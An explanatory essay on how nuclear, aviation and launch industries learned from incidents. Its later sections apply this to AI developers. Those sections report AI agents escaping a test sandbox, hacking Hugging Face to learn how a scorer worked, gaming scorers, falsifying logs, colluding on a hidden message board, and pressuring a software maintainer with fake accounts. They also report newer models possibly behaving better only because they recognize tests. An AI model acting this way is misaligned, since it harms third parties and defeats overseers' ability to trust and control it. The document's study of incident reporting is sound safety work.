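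## How reactor operators, airlines and launch companies learned from incidents

Designers can be wrong for years about how operators will react to a fault, and find out only when one occurs. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and since the reactor was running at only 9% power, it suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The company did not pass the warning on to other plants with its reactors. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, one of those plants. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

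Learning from an incident requires six steps. Someone has to detect a problem, report it, work out its cause, and tell everyone who might have the same problem. Those people then have to change what they do, and someone has to check that the change worked. After Davis-Besse, the fourth step, distribution, failed. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, an industry learns from about 53% of its incidents. If distribution succeeds only 10% of the time, the figure drops to 6%. Even perfect detection would then raise it to less than 7%, so money spent on any step except the weakest is mostly wasted.

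### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Other fuels can replace nuclear power, so an accident at one plant could lead the public to demand that all of them close. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," Detroit Edison's chief executive, Walter McCarthy, told other utility heads. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard history of INPO. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) draws on it to ask whether banks could use a similar organization.

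Utilities also share the financial risk of one another's accidents. Under the law reviewed in *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), every reactor owner can owe an extra premium after an accident anywhere in the country if the damage exceeds the liability insurance of the plant where it happened. The maximum is now roughly $160 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The utilities' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also receives INPO's evaluations, and a bad evaluation can raise a utility's insurance rates.

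INPO's chapter in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes how the organization collects records of events at plants, shares lessons from them and checks whether plants' responses have worked. A plant must send a first record of the most urgent events within six business days and a complete record of routine ones within 90 days. INPO's staff screen the records and issue reports at four levels. Recommendations at the top two levels are mandatory for members, while the lower two levels are for information only. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years and check whether its response to the mandatory recommendations has worked.

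Each inspection ends with a rating from 1 to 5. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives everyone's ratings by name, starting with the best. One chief executive described the method to Rees as "management by embarrassment." It put pressure on the chief executives, who could move money and staff, which a technical report to a plant manager might not have done.

INPO at first sent its full inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees found that the people writing them softened their criticism because chief executives worried about what the reports might expose them to. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and according to a later INPO chief, discussions became more candid. INPO still sends descriptions of events to every member. This confidentiality around the reports means the public can't check whether INPO's ratings are any good.

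Taylor and Wolak's main example of INPO's power is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO found serious problems there in several successive evaluations, and private meetings with the owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't resolve them. An industry panel then criticized senior management so harshly that the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms. The NRC also contributed to this result. It had ordered the plant's two reactors to shut down in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty, which gave the company a strong reason to listen to INPO.

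INPO has reduced its demands on plants as well as increased them, which is close to the opposite of a ratchet. Failures of main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, so in 2004 INPO began sending teams to review generators. It suspended those visits once performance improved, and resumed monitoring in 2016 when problems returned. In 2021 it cut back its involvement with the best plants and concentrated on the weakest. INPO could scale back because it had current figures on how often each kind of equipment failed, so it could tell when a check was no longer needed.

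The institute has a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, including employees on loan from utilities. That is about $1.2 million a year for each of the country's 94 reactors, though part of it pays for work abroad. At the prices Taylor and Wolak give, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns between $35,000 and $45,000 an hour above its running costs. INPO would cover its budget if it saved each reactor about a day and a half of lost operation a year. The budget doesn't include what utilities spend on following its recommendations.

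### How much of the improvement INPO can claim

American reactors now run far more reliably than they did in 1980. The figures below come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) is the industry's trade association, but most of the figures are simple counts.

| Measure | Early | Around 2000 | Recent |
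|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns, all reactors | 285 (1988) | 92 (2000) | 48 (2019) |
| Median share of possible output available | 62.7% (1980) | 91.1% (2000) | 93.4% (2018) |

The average refueling outage also shortened by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2018. Part of that gain came from doing more maintenance while reactors were running, which the NRC's rules came to allow. Even so, a plant that produces 93.4% of its possible output instead of 62.7% spreads its fixed costs over 49% more electricity, which lowers the fixed cost per unit of electricity by about a third. These improvements in operation happened in the same country and under the same regulator as the steep rise in construction costs.

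INPO was one of several possible causes. The NRC expanded its inspections after Three Mile Island and closed several badly run plants for years. State regulators began to reward high output. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the NRC also required plants from 1988 to assess systematically what could go wrong and how likely it was. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices.

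In *Learning by Accident*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) estimated how the risk of an unplanned reactor outage changed at 47 plants, using data on 5,349 periods of operation from 1976 to 1991. Their model accounted for the time since the last refueling and the length of the previous outage, because a reactor is more likely to stop soon after major repairs. Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower in 1986–1991.

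Accumulated operating experience doesn't explain this pattern well. The plants had opened around 1973 on average, so their years of experience roughly doubled between the first two periods and grew by another 60% by the third. If a steady experience curve had produced the first 20% fall, it would have produced a further fall of about 14%, but the actual fall was 36%. If the reforms after the accident were the cause, we would expect a delayed improvement, because training centers, simulators and new control-room designs took years to build.

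David and colleagues also point out that the riskiest plants improved most, as they would if inspectors had concentrated on them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the safest plants had less risk to reduce. Averaging David and colleagues' estimates in proportional terms gives a fall of about 58% for the riskiest plants and about 40% for the 15 safest. The safest plants also had so few outages that most of their improvements were not statistically significant. Some of the remaining gap may be luck, since plants with an unusually bad few years tend to do better afterward. But luck can't explain why the average halved, and the reforms seem to have helped nearly every plant.

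This study can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because both began their work at the same time and targeted the same shutdowns. Peach Bottom doesn't help much either, because outage risk at its two reactors was only 14% and 25% lower in 1986–1991 than before the accident, and neither change was statistically significant. Part of that period came before the new managers arrived, so the reforms may have worked later.

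Ownership and market prices are easier to test because they changed later. Unplanned shutdowns had already fallen from 285 to 80 by 1998, 86% of the total decline up to 2019, and the median sale was not until 2001. However, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associates the sales and the mergers that followed with a 10% gain in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages.

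Studies disagree about whether the sales also made plants safer. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared plants that utilities sold with those they kept, and found that safety improved after a sale. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems in this kind of analysis and reports a much smaller effect, which is not significant in data from before 2008. The most cautious reading is that the sales did not measurably reduce safety.

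Hausman's explanation is that a plant selling power at market prices loses profit when it shuts down, so its owner has a financial reason to prevent the malfunctions that cause shutdowns. Hausman adds that this depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. The incentive can also reverse. Taylor and Wolak note that power in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $3 million an hour, which gives its owner a strong reason to delay repairing a pump that might be faulty.

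INPO was probably responsible for a substantial share of the gains of the late 1980s, but nobody has measured that share. INPO could only embarrass a plant's owner, so its effect also depended on the NRC's power to close the plant.

### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation had a case similar to Davis-Besse. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

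The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a name and telephone number, and analysts may call to ask for more detail. They then return the identifying part of the form to the reporter and put an anonymous version of the report in a public database. If a report describes a current hazard to others, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

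Pilots who report incidents also get limited protection. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. A pilot who is unsure whether they broke a rule therefore has a personal reason to report.

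NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is cheap to run. *To Err Is Human* (Institute of Medicine, 2000) put its budget at about $2 million a year, when it received some 30,000 reports annually, or less than $70 per report. The number of reports later rose to around 100,000 a year. It is much harder to tell what the reports achieve. Since reporting is voluntary, more reports about a runway may mean that it has become more dangerous, or only that more pilots have heard about the waiver of penalties for those who report. NASA also has no power to make anyone act on its alerts.

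### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

In 1997 a White House commission proposed that the country cut its rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to work toward that goal. Its analysts studied past accidents by type, such as flying a working airplane into the ground, and listed measures that might have prevented them. They scored each measure by how much risk it would remove and how practical it was. Members then agreed on a plan and tracked how much of it each had carried out.

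The members supply most of the staff, so the team itself costs little. Airlines spend more on the equipment, procedures and training it selects. Scoring the measures first limits the plan's scope by excluding those that would remove little risk, even if a recent accident has made them popular.

The team reported that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Its work doesn't account for the whole decline, because airlines were also replacing old aircraft in those years, and in 2000 the FAA required airliners to carry improved systems that warn crews of approaching terrain. Fatal accidents had also become so rare that one more or one fewer large crash could change the percentage considerably. The voluntary plan and the rule on warning systems probably worked better together, since the plan took effect faster and the rule covered airlines that might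 have waited.

### Which accidents taught airlines most

Airlines seem to learn more from accidents that differ from earlier ones. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied the accidents and lesser incidents of American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose past events had more varied causes had lower accident rates afterward. The researchers think that varied causes force an airline to investigate more deeply, whereas after a series of similar events it can more easily settle for a simple answer such as blaming the pilot.

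Varied accidents may be a sign that an airline fixes its problems rather than a cause of better learning. An airline that keeps having the same kind of accident may have a fault it has failed to fix, and that fault will cause more accidents whatever the airline learns.

The benefit of variety appeared mainly at specialist airlines, which have a narrower range of operations. Generalist airlines learned more from other airlines' experience and from improvements in technology. This may be because generalists already have too much going on to interpret their own complicated events easily, but can use a clear lesson that someone else has worked out. Exchanging incident reports might therefore help large companies more than small ones, even though large companies have more incidents of their own.

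### Launch failures

Rocket launches offer a cleaner record because a failure to reach orbit is hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied orbital launches worldwide. They counted each organization's past successes and failures separately, whereas an ordinary experience curve adds them together, and they gave older experience less weight. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures lasted longer. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that organizations that failed spectacularly often did better in the long run.

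Chance alone can produce this result. Suppose 100 companies each launch two rockets, every rocket has a 50% chance of failing, and nobody learns anything. About 50 companies fail the first time, and about 25 of those fail again, so the group's failure rate drops from 100% to 50%. The failure rate of the other 50 rises from 0% to 50%. An economist who compared each company with its own past would wrongly conclude that companies learn from failure and become careless after success.

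*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports a more realistic version of this exercise. The researchers generated data in which no learning took place, and the standard statistical approach still found strong, significant learning from failure. When they applied improved methods to real data on liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning. These results don't refute the launch study, because transplants differ from rocket launches and launch organizations may have learned from their failures. But a drop in failures after an earlier failure is poor evidence of learning unless the analysis allows for chance.

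The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* suggests why failures might teach more than successes. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off the shuttle *Atlantis*'s fuel tank and hit one of its boosters. *Atlantis* returned safely, and NASA kept flying. In January 2003, foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing seven people. *Making the Most of Failure*, published in strategy+business, reports that investigators then went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews.

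NASA could have learned much of the same lesson from the *Atlantis* foam, but because the shuttle landed safely, it did not commit the money and authority for an investigation on that scale. In an experiment by Dillon and Tinsley (2008), people judged a manager whose space mission had escaped failure by luck about as favorably as one whose mission had simply succeeded. An organization that wants to learn before a disaster has to decide in advance which near misses it will investigate as if they had been failures.

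### Conditions that recur

The table compares how the industries divided the work.

| Link | Reactor operators | Airlines | Launch organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automatic shutdowns, visiting inspectors | Crews, controllers, flight recorders | Data sent back by the rocket |
| Reporting | Compulsory | Voluntary, with limited immunity | Failures are hard to hide |
| Analysis | INPO staff | NASA analysts, joint safety teams | A special investigation |
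| Distribution | Members only | Public database and alerts | Depends on the customer and government |
| Changed practice | Mandatory for serious matters | Agreed plans, or an FAA rule | Usually needed before the next launch |
| Check | Inspection about every two years | Tracking of the agreed plans | The next launch |

Lessons spread most easily between organizations with similar equipment. Davis-Besse's experience was relevant to Three Mile Island because both plants had the same make of reactor. After an upper-stage engine failed on Boeing's Delta III rocket in May 1999, engineers checked related engines on Lockheed Martin's Atlas before the Atlas flew again. The two companies were rivals, but they bought their engines from the same supplier, which had a strong incentive to warn both.

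Reactor operators could learn from frequent minor events without waiting for disasters. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, each reactor in David and colleagues' sample had about seven or eight unplanned outages a year. Engineers could make a change and see within a few years whether it had worked, whereas learning the same about a rocket that fails once in twenty launches may take a decade. But minor events help prevent serious ones only if they share the same causes. Before 1979, the reactor next to the one that melted at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants. A company that looked only at outage rates would have thought it the safest, even though it had the same valve flaw as the reactor that melted.

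People reported more, and more frankly, when the report could not easily hurt them. In aviation, NASA protects the individual pilot from the FAA, while in nuclear power, INPO protects the operating company from the public and its competitors. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the owner has not reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. Confidentiality would be hard to defend without such an exception.

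Learning from incidents also requires someone with the power to insist on changes and a duty to look for where they are needed. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial airplane had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data and the authority to close the helicopter route, but closed it only after the collision.

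## Sharing incidents between AI developers

OpenAI also had warnings it could have acted on sooner. In late May 2026, an internal team saw models under test reach the open internet from a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, but testing continued. Two weeks later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

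No exchange between labs would have fixed this, because the company running the test had the warnings itself. Sharing could help other developers work out afterward whether the same thing could happen to them.

### Who knew what in July 2026

| Date | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | Agents begin the attack | Nobody yet |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects an intrusion | Hugging Face |
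| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Everyone, but not whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | OpenAI finds that agents have also attacked its own systems | OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies connect the events | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |
| August 5 | OpenAI gives a talk at a security conference | Everyone |
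| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | Everyone |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether it had been affected. OpenAI took four more days to realize that the agents were its own. A reliable way to trace agents to the company running them would have helped, but a shorter reporting deadline would not have, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion publicly.

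Hugging Face's investigators tried to use commercial AI models to analyze the attack, but the models' usage policies blocked the work, so they ran an open-weight model on their own computers instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access without the restrictive filters, The Record reported. Any lab could easily arrange such access for incident responders in advance.

Other developers had to wait longer for information they could use. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, outside researchers were still asking which models were involved and what task they had been doing, according to Fortune (2026). The detailed reports came out 46 days after the attack began, and some questions still remained open, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

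### What METR established

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

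The trouble often began when OpenAI unknowingly gave agents tasks that were impossible to solve. Many agents received such tasks and looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Some also practiced falsifying the records of their actions. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

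OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions in advance. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behavior, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. But METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgment in drafting and editing. INPO had a similar difficulty with its early reports.

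OpenAI's own report partly filled the largest gap. According to The Next Web, it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This may be the most useful finding for a rival that trains its models similarly, but a full explanation would also reveal much about how OpenAI trains its own.

The investigation was expensive for its size. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly because AI agents had to read transcripts that were too long for people. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR did not notice the agents lying but could not rule it out. A rival company's model could check the same transcripts if OpenAI allowed it.

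### Who changed practice

OpenAI is the best-documented case. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists plans to secure its research network, monitor agents' reasoning, change its training, and centralize incident response. The report also concludes that the safeguards OpenAI already used on its public products would have detected the incident. Much of the remedy was therefore to extend those safeguards to internal tests, which takes computing power but little new design.

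Other labs at least looked for similar problems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how another had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. There is less public evidence that other developers rebuilt their test environments.

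AI developers received some of the lessons as official advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends restricting agents to intended communication channels and assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Both recommendations match what happened in July, but they are voluntary.

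### An incident that investigators could replay

Britain's AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026 while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

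AISI then replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, even though the same model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. This result gives other labs that had planned to rely on clearer instructions a reason to try something else.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their better behavior may come partly from recognizing the test. Running them through a new scenario with the same temptation would help show how much of the improvement does.

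METR could not run this kind of experiment on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it left investigators with only the transcripts. Keeping a secure copy for approved investigators to run would let them test a proposed fix on the model that had failed.

### Where reports go

OpenAI, METR, AISI and Anthropic all chose to publish their findings. The formal channels don't guarantee that rivals will see anything similar.

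| Channel | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Do rivals see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies, voluntarily | Other members | No published deadline | Members only |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only anonymized summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | State officials | 72 hours | Not routinely |
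| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | EU AI Office and national authorities | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No duty to share lessons |
| US federal guidance | Developers, voluntarily | NIST, NSA and CISA | The White House wants immediate disclosure | If the developer publishes |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | The public | Often after press coverage | Yes |

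The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the only one of these designed mainly for developers to learn from each other. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to safety or security, such as improving evaluations or incident response. The categories of information to be shared suit a new jailbreak better than an agent that escapes its operator's control, though the escape might qualify as a concerning capability. The brief says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't describe them. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that the Forum has also notified researchers at other firms about important findings that one member had published.

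The agreement covers only members of the Frontier Model Forum. The company behind Grok, which did poorly on Gray Swan's cheating test, is not a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, starting with voluntary exchanges, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

Incident-reporting laws also have gaps. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law mostly covers events involving death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's reporting deadline is shorter, while California and the EU set deadlines by severity. Illinois has a similar law, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report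 on implementing California's law.

OpenAI notified the EU about the incident, though it may not have been required to. The Next Web reports that the EU's rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work. The EU's definition of a serious incident was also written for AI systems rather than the models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Commission has tried to close part of this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents.

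Short reporting deadlines have a limited effect because they generally start when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false police tip and notified the department in early October, soon after finding it. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would have shortened the total delay of more than two months by at most a few days, whereas better detection could have eliminated most of it.

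*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The federal guidance now defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits or escape human oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The guidance does not treat a hacker tricking the agent into acting as the main cause of a control incident. A common definition would let investigators compare companies' records, provided the companies searched equally hard for incidents.

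### Proposals for an exchange center

Public databases cannot replace a private exchange. The AI Incident Database collects tangible harms from AI systems in use, so it leaves out most near misses inside labs. METR has separately documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

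Several proposals would go further. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, mainly to share information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international reporting pilot so that lessons would not stay within one company or country (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists incident information sharing as an area for future work. None of these proposals yet gives rival labs a working channel for sharing reports about runaway agents.

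Experts think such a channel would be valuable, though there may be cheaper improvements to make first. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists to help rank possible measures. Trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents came second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness. Shared plans for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness. (Some of the authors work for AI security companies that could gain from the paper's recommendations, a conflict they disclose.)

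### Why labs hold back

Competition law is one obstacle to sharing incidents. Companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree on prices or delay products together, so the Frontier Model Forum had to set up legal protections before its members could share anything. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal trouble. That guidance should cover sharing a newly discovered jailbreak. Reporting that a failed safety test has postponed a release is legally riskier, because it reveals a company's commercial plans to its rivals.

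Trade secrets are harder to separate from useful lessons. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

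This was an assessment of progress, but an incident report that explained in detail why training went wrong could raise the same concern. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since helping every lab build stronger models faster would increase the risk METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered. As a compromise, an independent team could read the full evidence and tell other labs only what to test for, though those labs would have to trust a conclusion they couldn't check.

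Liability gives companies another reason to write less. A candid report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which Hoefer notes could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over its incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November he sued the company, saying a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI itself disclosed the warnings from May and June, which are obvious evidence for such a case.

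OpenAI could hardly have kept this incident secret, because Hugging Face had already reported it. A lab has a stronger incentive to stay silent when nobody else knows about an incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends testing legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. NASA's program for pilots is a reasonable model because it protects people who report but does not excuse crimes or accidents. A lab's report could be inadmissible in court while its logs remained available as evidence. Victims could still sue, so the lab would have a financial reason to prevent the next incident.

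A report that spreads before other companies have fixed the same flaw can also help attackers. Labs can reduce this danger by sharing the fix first and the details later. To do this, they need a list of people at each company who can act on a confidential warning, which is much easier to compile before an incident.

Employees may have their own reasons to keep quiet. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and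 said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have said. A company is entitled to protect some information, but even if OpenAI's account is right, employees may now be slower to speak to evaluators without a lawyer's approval. California's whistleblower protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but don't clearly cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would protect the staff and the company's secrets.

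### When one fix serves many labs

Sharing incidents helps most when several labs have the same fault and can use the same repair. For example, the impossible tasks in the Hugging Face case came from a benchmark called ExploitGym, so if its developers find and remove such tasks, every lab that uses it benefits. A change to a setting in OpenAI's private network would help far fewer companies.

Suppose one lab spends $400,000 investigating a fault (the value of the computing credits METR used), and four other labs can each check for the fault and adapt the fix for $50,000. Sharing then costs the five labs $600,000, compared with $2 million if all five had the same incident and investigated it separately.

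The other labs might never have had the incident. In this example, sharing still saves money if each of them had more than a one-in-eight chance of it, because $50,000 is an eighth of $400,000. If the harm from an incident is counted as well, sharing is worthwhile at lower odds. But if the fix works only at the first lab, the others have spent $200,000 without any benefit.

### When reports add cost

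Collecting incident reports takes little work compared with reading them properly. Suppose five labs each write 200 reports a year, and each lab spends an hour assessing every report from the other four. Together they would spend 4,000 hours. If only ten of the 1,000 reports contained a lesson for other labs, that would be 400 hours per useful report. A central team could read every report once in 1,000 hours and pass on the ten useful ones, which would take the labs at most another 50 hours to read. This would cut the reading time by about 74%.

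GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training and internal use. The Forum warns in its issue brief that broad definitions can bury important reports among trivial ones, and it prefers to leave near misses to voluntary sharing. The Forum's members have an interest in narrow legal duties, but the problem it describes is real. Reactor operators made good use of reports on minor events because INPO had staff to screen them. If governments require near-miss reports without paying anyone to analyze them, safety work will expand but produce little learning.

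Sharing incidents can also make safety requirements ratchet up faster. Suppose each lab has one serious incident a year and responds with a new control that adds 2% to its safety work. If each lab responds only to its own incidents, its safety work grows by about 10% over five years. If five labs share every incident and each adopts every control, it grows by 64%. The controls adopted from other labs would cancel the 40% saving from full pooling in under seven years, even if every report were accurate and every control looked sensible by itself.

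Labs could avoid much of this growth by grouping incidents by cause before adding controls. If the five incidents had only two causes, two controls might be enough. A lab should also be able to reject a control if it records a test showing that its own models or systems do not have the fault.

Governments have responded to the summer's incidents with new demands, and OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen its law in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In October, the White House demanded immediate disclosure. Closing the gap in California's reporting threshold seems justified, because the threshold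 did not cover an attack on another company. Adding a permanent control for every unusual event would be much harder to justify.

### Measuring the difference

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of whether sharing works, as it is for pilots' reports to NASA. It could rise just because labs have started searching old logs, as several did after July, or fall because employees have become afraid to report.

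A better measure is how often a fault recurs at other labs after they receive the report. An exchange center could turn each incident into a simulation isolated from real systems and ask every member to run it. Checking that the change worked, the last step in learning from an incident, would then produce a number that members could compare.

The center could also test the value of its reports, but only those on minor faults, because it should never delay an urgent warning for this purpose. It would send each report immediately to three of six labs, chosen at random, and to the other three a month later. Just before the second group received it, all six would run the simulation. With 40 reports, the center would have 120 results from each group. If labs that had read the report failed 20% of the simulations and the others failed 40%, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

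Members would also need to record the hours they spent writing, reading and acting on reports, along with each control they added or removed. Suppose the early reports prevented 24 failures in the simulations and the six labs spent 2,400 hours on them. That would be 100 hours per failure prevented, not counting the ongoing work of maintaining new controls. Labs could compare that figure with the hours they would need to find the same faults on their own. If it rose year after year while the simulations stayed equally difficult, the exchange would be requiring more work for each lesson learned.

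## Outside audits and overlapping rules

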